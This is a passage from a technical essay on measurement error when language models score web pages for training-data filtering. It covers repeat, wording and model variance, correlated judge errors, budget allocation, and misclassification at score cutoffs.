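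The model row corresponds to a uniform shift. The two rows below it correspond to document-specific shifts, where some models are harsher than others on particular topics or essays. Which rows count as error depends on what the scores are meant to estimate. The figures below are calculated from the published variances and don't appear in the paper.

| What the score should estimate | Error variance of one call | Left after unlimited repeats | Share left |
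|---|---|---|---|
| This model's own average | 1,877 | 0 | 0% |
| The essay's position relative to others, across models | 5,593 | 3,716 | 66% |
| The essay's score, across models | 9,641 | 7,764 | 81% |

Whether repeats are enough therefore depends on what the scores are for. A developer who has built a corpus with one model and wants an auditor to reproduce the scores needs that model's own average, which enough repeats will estimate as precisely as necessary. But if the developer wants to remove hateful pages, the model's own severity and its disagreements with other models count as errors. These make up about four fifths of the error variance of one call, and averaging repeats from the same model doesn't remove them.

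Using one call to estimate the essay's score across models gives a typical error of about 98 points. Averaging three calls to the same model reduces the error to 92 points, while averaging one call to each of three different models reduces it to 57. On a single criterion, these errors correspond to roughly 0.49, 0.46 and 0.28 levels.

The 81% depends on the choice of models and on the temperature, which was 0.7. The 12 models include several versions from the same families, and the models in another selection would differ more or less from each other. Sunkavalli repeated part of the experiment at temperature zero and found that sampling had caused 38% to 100% of the repeat variance, depending on the model. Without that variance, averaging repeats would remove even less, so the surviving share would be higher.

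None of these targets is the correct score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a reliability of at least 0.80 from a single call, yet it scored the essays 189 points below the human graders on average. The English essays had two trained human raters, and on three of the four sets the best model was further from the human scores than the two raters were from each other. More calls to the same model would have estimated its average score more precisely, but most of the gap from the human scores would have remained.

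Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, studied material closer to value scores. Seven models from different companies, run at temperature 0, read managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls, about 3,900 words per call, and rated them on properties such as sentiment, political risk and aspects of corporate culture. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models scoring higher overall than others, and the remaining 32.2% mainly from disagreements over particular transcripts.

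The shared part varied widely around their averages. It was 74% for sentiment but only 13% for integrity, an aspect of culture and probably the closest thing in the study to a value score. At 13%, even the average over all seven models would have a reliability of only about 0.51 for the level of the score. The order of the transcripts is more reliable. The models' integrity scores had an average rank correlation of 0.32, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.77 for seven models under the Spearman-Brown formula.

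The same pattern appeared across the 13 measures. The seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 for the order of the transcripts on ten measures, but for the level of the scores on only five. A developer who averages over models still needs an anchor set and should keep the same models in the average throughout.

### A safety benchmark

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, made a similar calculation for safety judgments. Three models judged whether each of 141 chatbot replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate was safe. The study used five versions of the wording and repeated each combination eight times.

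Messing estimated how much each source contributes to the error of the benchmark's average:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge model | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge by item | 16.7% |
| Judge by wording | 12.4% |
| Repeats | Under 0.5% |

The usual approach is one model, one wording and one call per item. Messing projects that using three wordings with each of three models would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with all five wordings and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the usual approach and reduce the error by only another 5%.

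These results concern the error of a benchmark average, but a value filter acts on the score of each page. In an average over 141 items, repeat errors mostly cancel, even with one call per item, while a judge's leniency doesn't cancel because it shifts every item in the same direction. A single page's score has no such averaging, so repeat error matters much more, and Messing notes that it was a large component of the error for individual items. It also varied by subject. The published variances imply that two repeats would disagree on about 0.2% of verdicts about specialised advice but 6.6% of those about sex crimes, so the "under 0.5%" figure doesn't justify relying on a single call for pages about sex crimes.

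Another experiment by Messing does concern single items, using 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. When one model scored each reply with one wording, the higher-scoring reply matched the human vote in 67.0% of contests. Averaging the scores over three models and five wordings raised this to 72.5%. The average used 15 times as many calls, so some of the gain may come from ordinary repeat error cancelling out. Fifteen repeats with a single model and wording would have been a fairer comparison.

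### Wordings, votes and temperature

A scorer that gives the same score on every repeat can still give a different score when the instruction is reworded. Zhu simulated this with 210 answers and three wordings of the scoring instruction. For a given wording, the simulated scorer always returned the same score, so a repeat test would give a reliability of exactly 1. The variance between wordings was 0.177, compared with 0.996 between answers. When the calculation counted the differences between wordings as error, the reliability of a single score averaged 0.865.

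In this simulation, a change of wording moved every answer by the same amount, so the order of the answers never changed, and a developer could have corrected for the shift by moving the cutoff. Real changes of wording will usually also move some documents' answers more than others.

The simulation also shows that three wordings are too few to measure a uniform shift. Across simulated studies, the estimated wording variance had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the variance itself, and the reliability ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90% of studies. Three wordings provide only two independent comparisons between overall averages, however many answers the scorer reads. The estimate of document-specific shifts is much more precise because each of the 210 answers contributes its own comparisons.

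Real verdicts also depend on wording. Yagubyan compared two prompt wordings with the same meaning on ten questions and two models, running each version 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the two wordings in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and model. A few of these majorities may have been close enough to flip on a rerun with the same prompt, but clear majorities would not have flipped.

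Majority votes have a cost of their own. For the direct comparisons in the same study, Yagubyan measured how often a smaller number of runs produced the same winner as all 50:

| Questions | Runs to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time | Runs to match it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

A single run matched the majority 86.6% of the time, and taking the majority vote of 11 runs brings this to 95%. But 11 is an average over easy and hard questions, so it is more than most questions need and far too few for the rest. If each run has an 80% chance of choosing the answer that usually wins, the majority of seven runs will choose it 97% of the time. If the chance is 55%, reaching 95% takes about 270 runs.

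Averaging a value scorer's repeated scores is usually better than taking the most common one. For the quarrel page from the discussion of temperature, the most common score settles on 3 as the number of repeats grows. The average settles on 3.2, which shows that the page was nearer to a 4 than to a 2.

Lowering the temperature can make a scorer more repeatable but also more sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers to each of 40 questions, using 48 prompt wordings, both orders of the answers and four calls for every combination. For Qwen3.6-27B, the chance that two calls with the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% at a temperature of 1 to 0.6% at zero, but the part of the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Further tests on 320 new questions, and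 with 24 new wordings, confirmed the increase.

To illustrate the cause, suppose one wording gives the quarrel page a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another wording reverses those chances. At a temperature of 1, the averages over many repeats are 3.4 and 3.6, a difference of only 0.2 points. At zero, the first wording always gives a 3 and the second a 4, a difference of a full point. A developer who plans to average several calls should therefore leave the temperature above zero, unless the token probabilities are available.

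Few repeats can also make the wording look more important than it is, unless the developer subtracts the repeat error, as in the test of document length. In the 0-to-5 example, with two repeats per condition, the observed variance of the shifts would be about 0.15 + 0.25/2 = 0.275, nearly twice the real value of 0.15. Feng and colleagues tested their version of this correction on prompts with different labels but identical text, so the true wording effect was zero. The estimate was 0.041 without the correction and −0.005 with it.

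### Repeats that are not independent

The averaging rule assumes that the repeat errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then the average of *k* scores is only as precise as this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent scores never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores, however many scores the developer adds. With a correlation of 0.1, ten scores are equivalent to about five independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than ten.

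A scorer's repeated scores might be correlated because of a fault on one server, a busy hour that changes how the software batches requests, or writing several scores in one reply. Suppose each page's score has an extra variance of 0.05 from one day to the next. The average of five repeats on the same day then has a variance of 0.05 + 0.25/5 = 0.10. Spreading the repeats over five days reduces it to 0.06 without adding any repeats.

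Żatuchin argues that repeats are never independent, because they share a prompt and a model and because each word in a reply depends on the words before it. I think the second reason is mistaken, because dependence between words within one reply doesn't connect that reply to a separate call. The first reason holds only if the scores are meant to estimate something beyond this prompt and this model, in which case the shared prompt and model are the source of the correlation. In the 0-to-5 example, the correlation ρ is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375, so four repeats are equivalent to about 1.88 independent scores. Dividing 0.40 by that number gives 0.2125, the same error variance as before.

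Different models' errors aren't independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the test. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

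*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten open models equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Choosing models from different families, changing the prompt style or retraining with another random seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. A mixed panel is still worth having, but it provides much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

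Both studies measured errors against known correct answers, but the essay calculation above did not. The 81% leaves out errors that all the models share, because those errors don't add to the variance between models. If all 12 essay models undervalued irony, for instance, essays that used it would look worse than they are, and averaging all 12 models' scores wouldn't correct that. Only comparison with careful human ratings can reveal such errors.

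### Dividing a fixed budget

The document-specific variance in the 0-to-5 example was 0.15. Suppose 0.10 of that comes from the model and 0.05 from the wording, and the developer can afford six calls per page.

| Six calls per page | From the model | From the wording | From repeats | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording, six repeats | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.192 |
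| One model, six wordings | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.150 |
| Three models, one wording, two repeats each | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Three models, two different wordings each | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

The contribution from repeats is the same in every row, since each page gets six calls regardless. A call under a new condition reduces repeat error just as much as a plain repeat does, and it also reduces the shifts. If every call costs the same, the developer should therefore change something on each one, provided that all the versions are acceptable and measure the same thing. (Correlations between models would make the advantage smaller.)

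Plain repeats become worthwhile when they are cheaper. Some interfaces return several separate replies to one input and charge for reading the input only once. If reading the page and rubric costs *a* and each reply costs *b*, the best number of replies per condition is about

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_s^2}}$$

For a scorer that answers with one digit, reading the page might cost nine times as much as replying. If the repeat variance is 0.25 and the variance of shifts between conditions is 0.15, the best number of replies per condition, *r*\*, is about 3.9. Counting each reply as one unit, two conditions with four replies each cost 26 units and give an error variance of 0.106. With one reply each, they cost 20 units and give a variance of 0.20. If the model writes a long explanation that costs as much as reading the page, *r*\* falls to about 1.3, and one reply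 per condition is enough.

Messing recommends a small pilot with the factors that will vary in practice. For a value scorer, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the score should estimate. If the target is one scorer's own average, spend the whole budget on repeats, spread over several days, and skip the remaining steps.
2. List the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the model, the wording and the order of the levels. Leave out anything with a known better setting. If reading the whole page is affordable, averaging it with scores of the first 512 tokens only adds error.
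3. Choose about 200 pages, most of them near the cutoff. Score each one with three models and four wordings, twice per combination. This takes 4,800 calls.
4. Estimate the repeat variance from the pairs of identical calls. Then estimate the shifts, subtracting the repeat error that remains in each average.
5. Correct each model's overall severity with anchor pages. Four wordings can't measure uniform shifts well, so use the same wordings for every page to keep those shifts equal.
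6. Calculate the expected error of each affordable design, as in the table, and choose the one with the lowest.
7. Score another 100 pages twice with the complete design, using different models and wordings the second time, and check that the two sets of averages differ by about as much as the calculation predicts.

The developer shouldn't use a model's stated confidence to decide which pages need extra calls. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that models agreed no better on the transcripts where both reported high confidence. Disagreement between the first two or three calls is a more direct signal, although those calls can agree by chance.

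Six calls per page may be impractical for a large corpus, where the scores will only be used to train a small classifier. Scoring more pages is then probably better than scoring the same pages repeatedly, because the classifier learns from many similar pages and the run-to-run errors in their scores partly cancel. The classifier will still learn any bias that one model has against a whole type of page, so the developer should assign pages at random to several models for labelling.

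## What the remaining noise does at a cutoff and in corpus averages

A filter either keeps or drops a document, so an error in the document's score matters only if it moves the score across the cutoff. Averaging repeated scores reduces the run-to-run error but usually doesn't eliminate it. The effect of the remaining error on the training data depends mainly on how many documents have long-run average scores near the cutoff.

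### The chance of a wrong decision

Suppose a developer keeps pages that score 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher is better. If the repeat errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that the filter drops page *d* after averaging *k* scores is

$$P_{d} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - m_d}{\sigma_e/\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

Here *t* is the cutoff, $m_d$ is the page's long-run average, $\sigma_e$ is the repeat standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Two independent runs disagree about the page with probability $2P_d(1-P_d)$. With a repeat standard deviation of 0.5, the results are:

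| Long-run average | Chance of a drop, one call | Two runs disagree, one call | Chance of a drop, nine calls | Two runs disagree, nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 42% | 49% | 27% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 16% | 27% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 4.0 | 2% | 4% | about 0 | about 0 |

Every drop in the table is an error, since all four pages average at least 3. Nine calls almost eliminate the error for the page at 3.5, but the page at 3.1 still has a 27% chance of being dropped. Reducing that to 5% would take 68 calls. More calls don't help a page that averages exactly 3.

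Let *g* be the share of the corpus per point of the scale around the cutoff. If the pages are spread evenly there, the share on the wrong side is about $0.80\,g\,\sigma_e/\sqrt{k}$, and two runs disagree on about $1.13\,g\,\sigma_e/\sqrt{k}$. With 10% of pages per point, one call per page puts 4.0% of the corpus on the wrong side, and two runs disagree on 5.6%. Averaging nine calls per page reduces these shares to 1.3% and 1.9%.

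Most of these mistakes are small. With one call, misplaced pages have long-run average scores that are, on average, about 0.3 points from the cutoff. This is somewhat reassuring if the scorer's long-run average is a good measure of a page's values, but the calculation can't show whether it is.

### When one call returns a whole number

The normal approximation works poorly for a single whole-number score. A page with an average of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might have an 8% chance of a 2, a 74% chance of a 3 and an 18% chance of a 4. The filter keeps scores of 3 or higher, so one call would drop this page 8% of the time, while the normal approximation gives 42%.

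The corresponding page below the cutoff has an 18% chance of a 2, a 74% chance of a 3 and an 8% chance of a 4. It averages 2.9, so the filter should drop it, but with a single call it keeps the page 82% of the time. With single whole-number scores, the rule "keep 3 or above" works roughly like a cutoff of 2.5 on the long-run average.

| Long-run average | Correct decision | Chance of a drop, one whole-number score | Chance of a drop, average of nine |
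|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Drop | 18% | 60% |
| 3.1 | Keep | 8% | 17% |

Averaging nine calls makes the filter stricter, because an average can fall between 2 and 3. Averaging corrects many errors at 2.9 but doubles the error rate at 3.1. A developer who wants more consistent scores without a stricter filter should therefore lower the cutoff for averages to about 2.5.

### Ties at the boundary

Some developers choose what share of documents to remove rather than choosing a cutoff score. With only six possible scores, the boundary will usually fall among documents with the same score, so developers need some other way to choose which of them to keep.

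Reddy and colleagues ran into this problem with the language-model filter they compared with their gradient method. Qwen 3 8B scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a collection of fine-tuning data, using the 0-to-5 safety rubric by Maini and colleagues. They wanted to remove the worst 20%, and used a seeded random draw to choose which examples with the boundary score to remove. The draw kept the order of the file from affecting the choice, and the fixed seed made the choice reproducible, but with a different seed they would have removed different examples.

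The draw may have decided most of the removals. In seven subsets, mainly mathematics, code, tables and science, the filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples. Reddy and colleagues attribute the nearly equal rates in mathematics to a judge that considers only surface content. A simpler explanation is that almost all these examples scored 0 and the cutoff fell among examples tied at that score, so the draw removed nearly the same share of each subset.

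This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the number of examples at each score. If it is right, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and roughly three quarters of the removed examples were harmless ones picked by chance. Another draw from the same scores would then share only about 38% of its removals with the first.

The results for different removal shares are broadly consistent with this. One type of attack on Llama 3.2 1B succeeded 38% of the time when the model was trained on unfiltered data, 35% with the worst 10% removed, 39% with the worst 20% removed, and 43% with the worst 40% removed. Removing a random 20% gave a rate of 40%. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues suggest that beyond 10% the judge began removing harmless-looking data that supports safety. Choosing at random among documents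 scored zero would also remove such data.

### Scores that separate tied documents

Offering the model more score levels doesn't guarantee fewer ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, at a temperature of zero. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of replies to the same prompt tied.

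Choosing the top-scoring reply, breaking ties at random, gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Ties were part of the reason, but even when two scores differed, the higher one belonged to the better reply only 68% of the time. Unrelated web pages differ more than replies to one prompt, so they would probably tie less often, except in the large group of harmless pages. Ratings can also crowd together at the favourable end of a scale, as *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found with ten scores per reply at a temperature of 0.7.

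Averaging repeated scores creates intermediate values, so the average of nine calls on a scale from 0 to 5 has 46 possible results, compared with six for a single call. Weighting each possible score by its token probability can separate tied documents with only one call, as *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether these finer differences are meaningful. They had models score pairs of replies for which people had already chosen the better one. On a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. Within those ties, the probability-weighted average was higher for the better reply 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama, compared with 50% for a random draw. A 99-point scale reduced ties for Llama to 24% but raised them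 slightly for GPT-4o, to 20%.

Weighting helped less when the model explained its score first. It raised Llama's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% without an explanation and from 69.6% to 72.7% with one. Wang and colleagues confirmed that explanations concentrate the probability on fewer scores. For longer documents, *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) reports that weighting a model's scores of company disclosures better separated companies on a climate "A List" from other companies.

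A value scorer may still put nearly all its probability on 0 for most harmless pages. Two such pages might get weighted scores of 0.001 and 0.002, so they no longer tie, but their order may have little to do with values. If removing the planned share of pages would mean removing some from this group, it is better to remove fewer.

### Why the highest scores fall on rescoring

Developers who repeat the best pages in training select the highest scores. A high score can come from a good page or from a favourable repeat error, so the selected pages have, on average, been lucky. If both the long-run averages and the errors are normally distributed, a second, independent call lowers the selected group's average by about

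$$(1-\mathrm{ICC})(\bar{x}_{\text{selected}}-\bar{x}_{\text{all}})$$

Suppose the corpus averages 2, with a variance of 1.0 between pages and a repeat variance of 0.25, which gives an ICC of 0.80. The top 10% of pages on one call average 3.96. When the developer scores them again, their average falls to 3.57. If the developer selects on the average of nine calls instead, the group averages 3.78 at first and 3.73 on rescoring, so it is the better group despite its lower initial average.

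Selection also favours pages whose scores vary widely. If a developer repeats pages scoring 4 or above, a page that averages 3 has a 16% chance of reaching the cutoff on one call when its standard deviation is 1, but less than a 0.1% chance when its standard deviation is 0.3. The repeated pages will therefore include some ambiguous ones.

To find out how much luck raised the selected pages' scores, the developer can rescore a random sample of them and report only the new scores. Scores can fall even if the provider hasn't changed the model. Pages that the developer removes for their low scores will score higher, on average, the second time.

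### More calls near the cutoff

Most pages are so far from the cutoff that one call is enough to decide whether they pass. A two-stage procedure scores every page once, then makes several more calls for each page whose first score falls in a band around the cutoff. For those pages, the filter uses only the average of the new scores.

Continue the example with a repeat standard deviation of 0.5 and 10% of pages per point of the scale. With eight extra calls for pages in the band, the normal approximation gives:

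| Procedure | Calls per page in the corpus | Pages on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| One call for every page | 1 | 4.0% |
| Eight more within half a point of the cutoff | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Eight more within one point of the cutoff | 2.6 | 1.4% |
| Nine calls for every page | 9 | 1.3% |

Rescoring only the pages that first score within one point of the cutoff uses 71% fewer calls than scoring every page nine times and is nearly as accurate. With a cutoff of 3 on a whole-number scale, those are the pages that first score 2, 3 or 4. The saving is larger if fewer pages score in that range.

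Two studies tested more elaborate versions in simulations. To reduce the largest error in any reply's average score, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, began with the same number of calls for each of 1,000 chatbot replies, then directed further calls to replies with highly variable scores and few calls so far. They report that 50,000 calls allocated this way do about as well as 100,000 spread evenly. Across the eight combinations of two models and four qualities, the largest error was lower with the smaller budget in four and higher in the other four.

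That method isn't designed for a filter. It would use many calls on a page with unstable scores that average 0.5, even though the page has almost no chance of reaching 3. The initial stage also used about 20 calls per reply, which is far too many for a corpus. Saha and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing items near decision boundaries.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to filtering. The researchers estimated how many of 100 chatbot replies had more than a 75% chance of getting 5 out of 5 from a judge. After each simulated call to the judge, the software updated its estimates and chose the reply where another call was expected to most reduce the uncertainty in that count. This took 81% to 88% fewer calls than dividing them equally among the replies to reach the same accuracy. The researchers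 chose a threshold with few replies near it, so the savings might be smaller for a filter with many pages near its cutoff.

### Errors that selective rescoring can add

The rule for choosing which pages to rescore can bias the filter. Suppose the developer rescores only pages that fail. A page that averages 2.9 passes on the first call 42% of the time. If it fails, the average of eight new scores reaches 3 about 29% of the time. Its total chance of passing rises to 59%, so the extra calls make a wrong decision more likely. Rescoring pages on both sides of the cutoff avoids this bias. Fixing the number of extra calls in advance also avoids bias, because stopping as soon as a page passes lets through pages that scored high by chance.

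Some uncertain pages never score inside the band. A page equally likely to score 0 or 5 averages 2.5, but neither score is near 3, so the first score determines whether the page passes the cutoff. If the scorer replies with only a digit, saving the token probabilities would identify many of these pages. Otherwise, the developer can estimate how common they are by rescoring a random sample from outside the band.

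Split scores like these also caused problems for Kher and colleagues. One of their statistical models assumed that each reply's scores clustered around a single value, but Gemma-4-31B put much of its probability at both ends of the scale for some replies. The software directed many calls to those replies, and the uncertainty narrowed around a wrong estimate. Its 90% intervals contained the correct count in only 13% to 23% of simulated runs. A more flexible model, which estimated the probability of each score separately, didn't have this problem.

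Extra calls at temperature zero may add little, as *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) also notes. If the first stage already uses token probabilities, the second stage should use a different model or wording, because repeating the same call would add very little.

### Averages over many documents

As in the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, repeat errors mostly cancel in a corpus average, even when individual scores vary. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, with GPT-4o Mini as the scorer. The model scored 200 items per task ten times, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed seed, on several measures that each ran from 0 to 1.

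The 95% intervals for the mean were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. A single item's scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054. For faithfulness, which measures whether an answer keeps to its source, independent errors of that size would give one run's average over 200 items an interval about 0.012 wide, but the reported width was 0.014. For noise sensitivity, the expected width was 0.015 and the reported width was 0.021. A few very unstable items, or errors that affected many items in the same run, could explain the wider intervals.

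Changing the scorer moved the average much further. On faithfulness, Mistral-Large-3 gave a mean of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. The gap of 0.075 is more than five times the width of GPT-4o Mini's interval. Scoring 20,000 items instead of 200 would make the interval about ten times narrower but leave the gap unchanged, because the gap is a uniform shift. A developer who compares two corpora should therefore score both with the same model version during the same period.

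Repeats are also a poor use of calls if the developer only wants the corpus average. With *N* randomly chosen pages and *k* calls for each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2/k}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between pages. If that variance is 1.0 and the repeat variance is 0.25, scoring 10,000 pages once gives a standard error of 0.011 points. Scoring 1,000 pages ten times costs the same number of calls but gives 0.032. After a two-stage filter, the developer should calculate the average from the first scores, because every page has one.

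The share of pages above a cutoff is less reliable than the average score, because noise can bias it. Suppose the pages' long-run average scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 4. The true share at or above the cutoff is 2.3%. With a repeat standard deviation of 0.5, scoring each page once gives 3.7%. Many more pages lie just below 4 than just above it, so noise moves more pages up across the cutoff than down. On a large corpus, every run would give nearly the same 3.7%, although different pages would reach 4 each time.
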